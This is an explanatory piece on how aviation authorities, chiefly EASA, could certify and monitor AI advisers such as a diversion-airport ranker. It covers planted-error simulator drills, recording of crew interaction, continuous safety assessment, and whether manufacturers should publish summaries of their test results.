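In aviation, regular simulator training may be a better place for drills. Airline pilots typically return to the simulator every six months. An airline with 500 two-pilot crews could plant one wrong recommendation in each session and observe 1,000 crew decisions a year, with nobody at risk. The pilots would already have used the adviser for months before the drill. The airline would need several scenarios because pilots would talk to each other about the session.

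### Staged introduction

In a staged introduction, the authority first approves AI where a failure would do limited harm, then allows riskier uses as experience accumulates. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper sets the initial limit for airborne AI at Design Assurance Level C, the level that Daedalean's traffic detectors are meant to meet. EASA says it will revisit this limit after more experience with the technology.

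The limit reduces the harm a wrong output can do, but crews can still come to depend on the system. Experience with a low-risk function also may not transfer to a more critical one. For example, a pilot might accept a poor cruising altitude without checking it, which wastes some fuel, but carefully check a recommended diversion airport.

For AI used in training, EASA expects an overlap period when the system enters service, so that the organisation can validate its performance. An airline could do something similar with the diversion adviser by having it rank airports without showing the crew. After several hundred diversions, the airline would know how often the adviser's first choice was unsuitable and what crews chose without it. The airline would still need to test how crews respond when they see the ranking, including whether they over-rely on it.

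### What EASA wants systems to record

Objective EXP-09 in EASA's concept paper requires applicants to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after the event, how the AI behaved and how it interacted with the end user. Recording should start automatically no later than the system does and continue while the system operates.

The data have three uses. An airline can monitor whether its crews use the system safely, for example through its existing flight data monitoring. The applicant can check the system's performance across all its users. Investigators can reconstruct an accident, but this requires airborne equipment to have memory that survives a crash.

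For the first two uses, the record should show when the system departed from its expected behaviour, how serious the departure was, and what the system's inputs and outputs were. It should also show longer-term trends. For accident investigation, EASA wants the record to show when communication or cooperation between the AI and the end user deteriorated. This may require recording people's voices or capturing images of what they did at their workstations, which pilots and controllers may see as surveillance.

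In the diversion example, a good record would contain the ranking, the inputs behind it, the time the captain took to accept it and whether anyone opened the weather page. The last two items are useful even when the ranking is right. In 200 diversions, an adviser that is wrong in 1 of 1,000 cases would produce only 0.2 wrong rankings on average, so the airline would learn almost nothing about how crews handle them. But if crews opened the weather page in 120 of the 200, the airline could estimate the rate at 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 67%. A fall from 90% to 60% would be a clear warning, although opening the page doesn't prove that a crew would notice the ice report.

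EXP-09 does not explicitly require records of routine checks. An applicant could read it as covering only departures from expected behaviour, which may not include a crew accepting a correct ranking without checking it. EASA could close this gap by requiring applicants to record the checks that their safety assessment depends on.

### Continuous safety assessment

EASA wants the safety assessment to continue after approval. Under objective SA-02, the applicant identifies the data needed to detect problems and confirm that the design assumptions still hold. Under SA-03, the applicant defines measures, target values, thresholds and review periods in advance. EASA suggests putting the in-service data into the original safety assessment to check whether the system still meets its safety objectives.

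EASA's main example is that the model's inputs may drift away from the conditions in its training data. The same method would suit assumptions about people. An applicant could assume that crews open the weather page in at least 90% of diversions. It would then review the figure every six months and commit to changing the design or training if it falls below 80%. Setting the threshold before approval makes it harder to explain away a bad result later.

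EASA has also published guidance on what manufacturers of large aeroplanes should do when crews behave unexpectedly. It released a draft memorandum, *Analysis of occurrence reports and determination of possible unsafe conditions*, in 2023. *Certification Memoranda Overview* (2024) dates the final version 30 August 2024. The memorandum covers any crew action or inaction that preceded a safety event, in flight or in an airline's simulator training, so a failed simulator drill could qualify.

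The draft has three steps. Suppose a crew accepts the icy runway, but an air traffic controller mentions the ice and the crew goes elsewhere:

1. **Did the crew depart from what the manufacturer assumed at certification?** If the manufacturer assumed that crews would check the weather page, they did.
2. **Why?** The cause may lie in the design, the procedures, the training or a combination. Here the page was one screen away, and perhaps no checklist mentioned it.
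3. **Could it lead to an unsafe condition?** The manufacturer considers how the event could have ended in foreseeably worse circumstances. Without the controller's remark, the aeroplane might have run off the runway.

For equipment failures, a manufacturer can argue that a dangerous event is too improbable to count as an unsafe condition. The draft doesn't allow this argument for human performance because a probabilistic approach is "usually considered not feasible". The manufacturer must instead show that the means of preventing, detecting and managing the problem are robust enough to make the event unlikely. If EASA finds an unsafe condition, it can order a change to the design, the manuals or the training requirements, with a deadline based on engineering judgement, service experience and the size of the fleet.

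The first step works only if the manufacturer wrote down its assumptions. If it never stated that crews would check the weather, it could conclude that the captain did nothing unexpected. FlightGlobal reports that EASA has proposed a separate method for validating assumptions about crew behaviour in hazard assessments, including how crews recognise and diagnose a failure. If the two documents were used together, manufacturers would test their assumptions before approval and compare them with events afterwards.

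EASA's *Final Certification Memorandum CM-21.A-A-003* is not binding, but it is based on EU design rules that are. As published by EASA, those rules require approval holders to report any occurrence they know of that has led or may lead to an unsafe condition. Manufacturers depend on airlines to learn of these occurrences. According to the memorandum, EASA has also issued a bulletin reminding airlines to report events involving crew behaviour to manufacturers. A crew that skips a check and lands safely has little reason to report anything, so the memorandum complements recorded data but cannot replace them.

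### Approving first and learning in service

Serious proposals all require some evidence before approval, but not complete evidence. They differ in how much applicants may leave until afterward.

Those who would leave more evidence collection until after approval can argue that some evidence can only be gathered in service. Neogi and colleagues point out that gaps in knowledge may be impossible to detect until a system has operated for a long time, and that it may be unclear what to monitor until a problem emerges. Delaying approval may also allow accidents that the system would have prevented. And if authorities require service experience before they approve anything, nobody can gain that experience. In October 2025, AOPA reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation.

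The first approvals may come soon. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expects them to cover systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, thought a traffic detector could be approved in early 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service, but that approval remains unconfirmed.

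Those who want more evidence before approval can reply that passengers have not agreed to take part in a test. Authorities also find it harder to withdraw equipment after airlines have bought it and trained for it than to refuse it at the start. When operators miss something in service, the error may go unnoticed, since most such errors do not end in an accident.

There is no good reason to wait until a system is in service to discover that crews often miss its errors, because a simulator trial can show this first. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 flights a year with a landing adviser that is wrong on 1 flight in 1,000, and crews miss 10% of its errors. The fleet will have about ten misses a year, the first after five weeks on average. A simulator trial with 30 independent planted errors would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one miss.

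If crews miss only 0.1% of the errors, the same 30 trials would probably show no misses, and the fleet would have one miss in ten years on average. Service data are the only realistic way to learn about such rare events, and even a large fleet would need a long time to collect enough. An authority can therefore reasonably require applicants to rule out common misses before approval and to monitor for rare misses and changes in crew habits afterwards. Approval should include conditions, such as a review after a year and a threshold at which the airline must stop using the system.

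Neogi and colleagues want to use the data to find problems before even a near miss occurs. That favours measures such as how often crews perform a check, which can change long before an accident.

### Confidential results

Applicants submit most of their test results to the authority without publishing them, so outsiders often cannot compare the methods or the results.

In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA focuses on the authorities' own access to evidence. It suggests they ask what documents, audits and test evidence they need, and which of these need independent assessment. It also encourages them to share lessons internationally, but none of this requires applicants to publish anything.

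Companies have good reasons to keep test reports confidential besides protecting trade secrets. The reports can reveal where a product fails, which could help attackers. Pilots who have read about a planted error will expect it in the next trial. And if every bad result becomes public, a company may choose easier tests.

Evidence is hard to accumulate when manufacturers keep their trials secret. If ten manufacturers each ran a trial equivalent to 103 independent tests and no participant missed an error, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 0.3% for the combined trials, compared with 3% for each alone. The trials can be combined this way only if their systems, tasks and errors are similar enough, and nobody can judge that without seeing the methods. Publishing the methods would also let pilots' associations and researchers check whether an applicant planted plausible errors or only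 absurd ones.

Applicants could avoid much of this conflict by publishing a summary instead of the full report. The summary could include the number of operators who took part, their experience, the kinds of error the testers planted, how many errors the operators missed and how much correct advice they rejected. The model, training data and exact scenarios could remain confidential. A company might still prefer not to reveal a high miss rate, but airlines and hospitals have a strong claim to that figure because their staff will have to catch the errors.
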